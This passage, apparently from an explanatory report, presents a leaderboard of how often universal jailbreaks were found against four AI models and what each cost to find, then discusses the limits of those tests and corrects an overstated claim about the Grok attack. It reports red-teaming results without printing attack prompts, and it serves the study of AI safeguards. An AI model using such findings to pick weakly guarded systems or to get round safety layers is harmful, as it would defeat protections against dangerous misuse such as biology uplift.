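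| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Estimated cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound, because the researchers found no successful combination from which to calculate a cost. All the dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Other ways of estimating the cost changed the amounts but not the ranking of the models, because the differences between them are large.

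*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every domain. The technical report supports a narrower claim. A combination had to work in only one domain to count, and even the expert combinations produced no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

These tests cover whole safeguard systems, including the main model's refusal training, any filters on prompts and replies, and any monitoring of its reasoning. They can't show how much a classifier contributed or whether a specialist would have done better than a generalist judge. Timm and colleagues recommend independent filters that read text or activations, so that one layer can catch what another misses. Because they excluded every attack method that adapts to the tested system's responses, an adaptive attacker might break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than $14,000.
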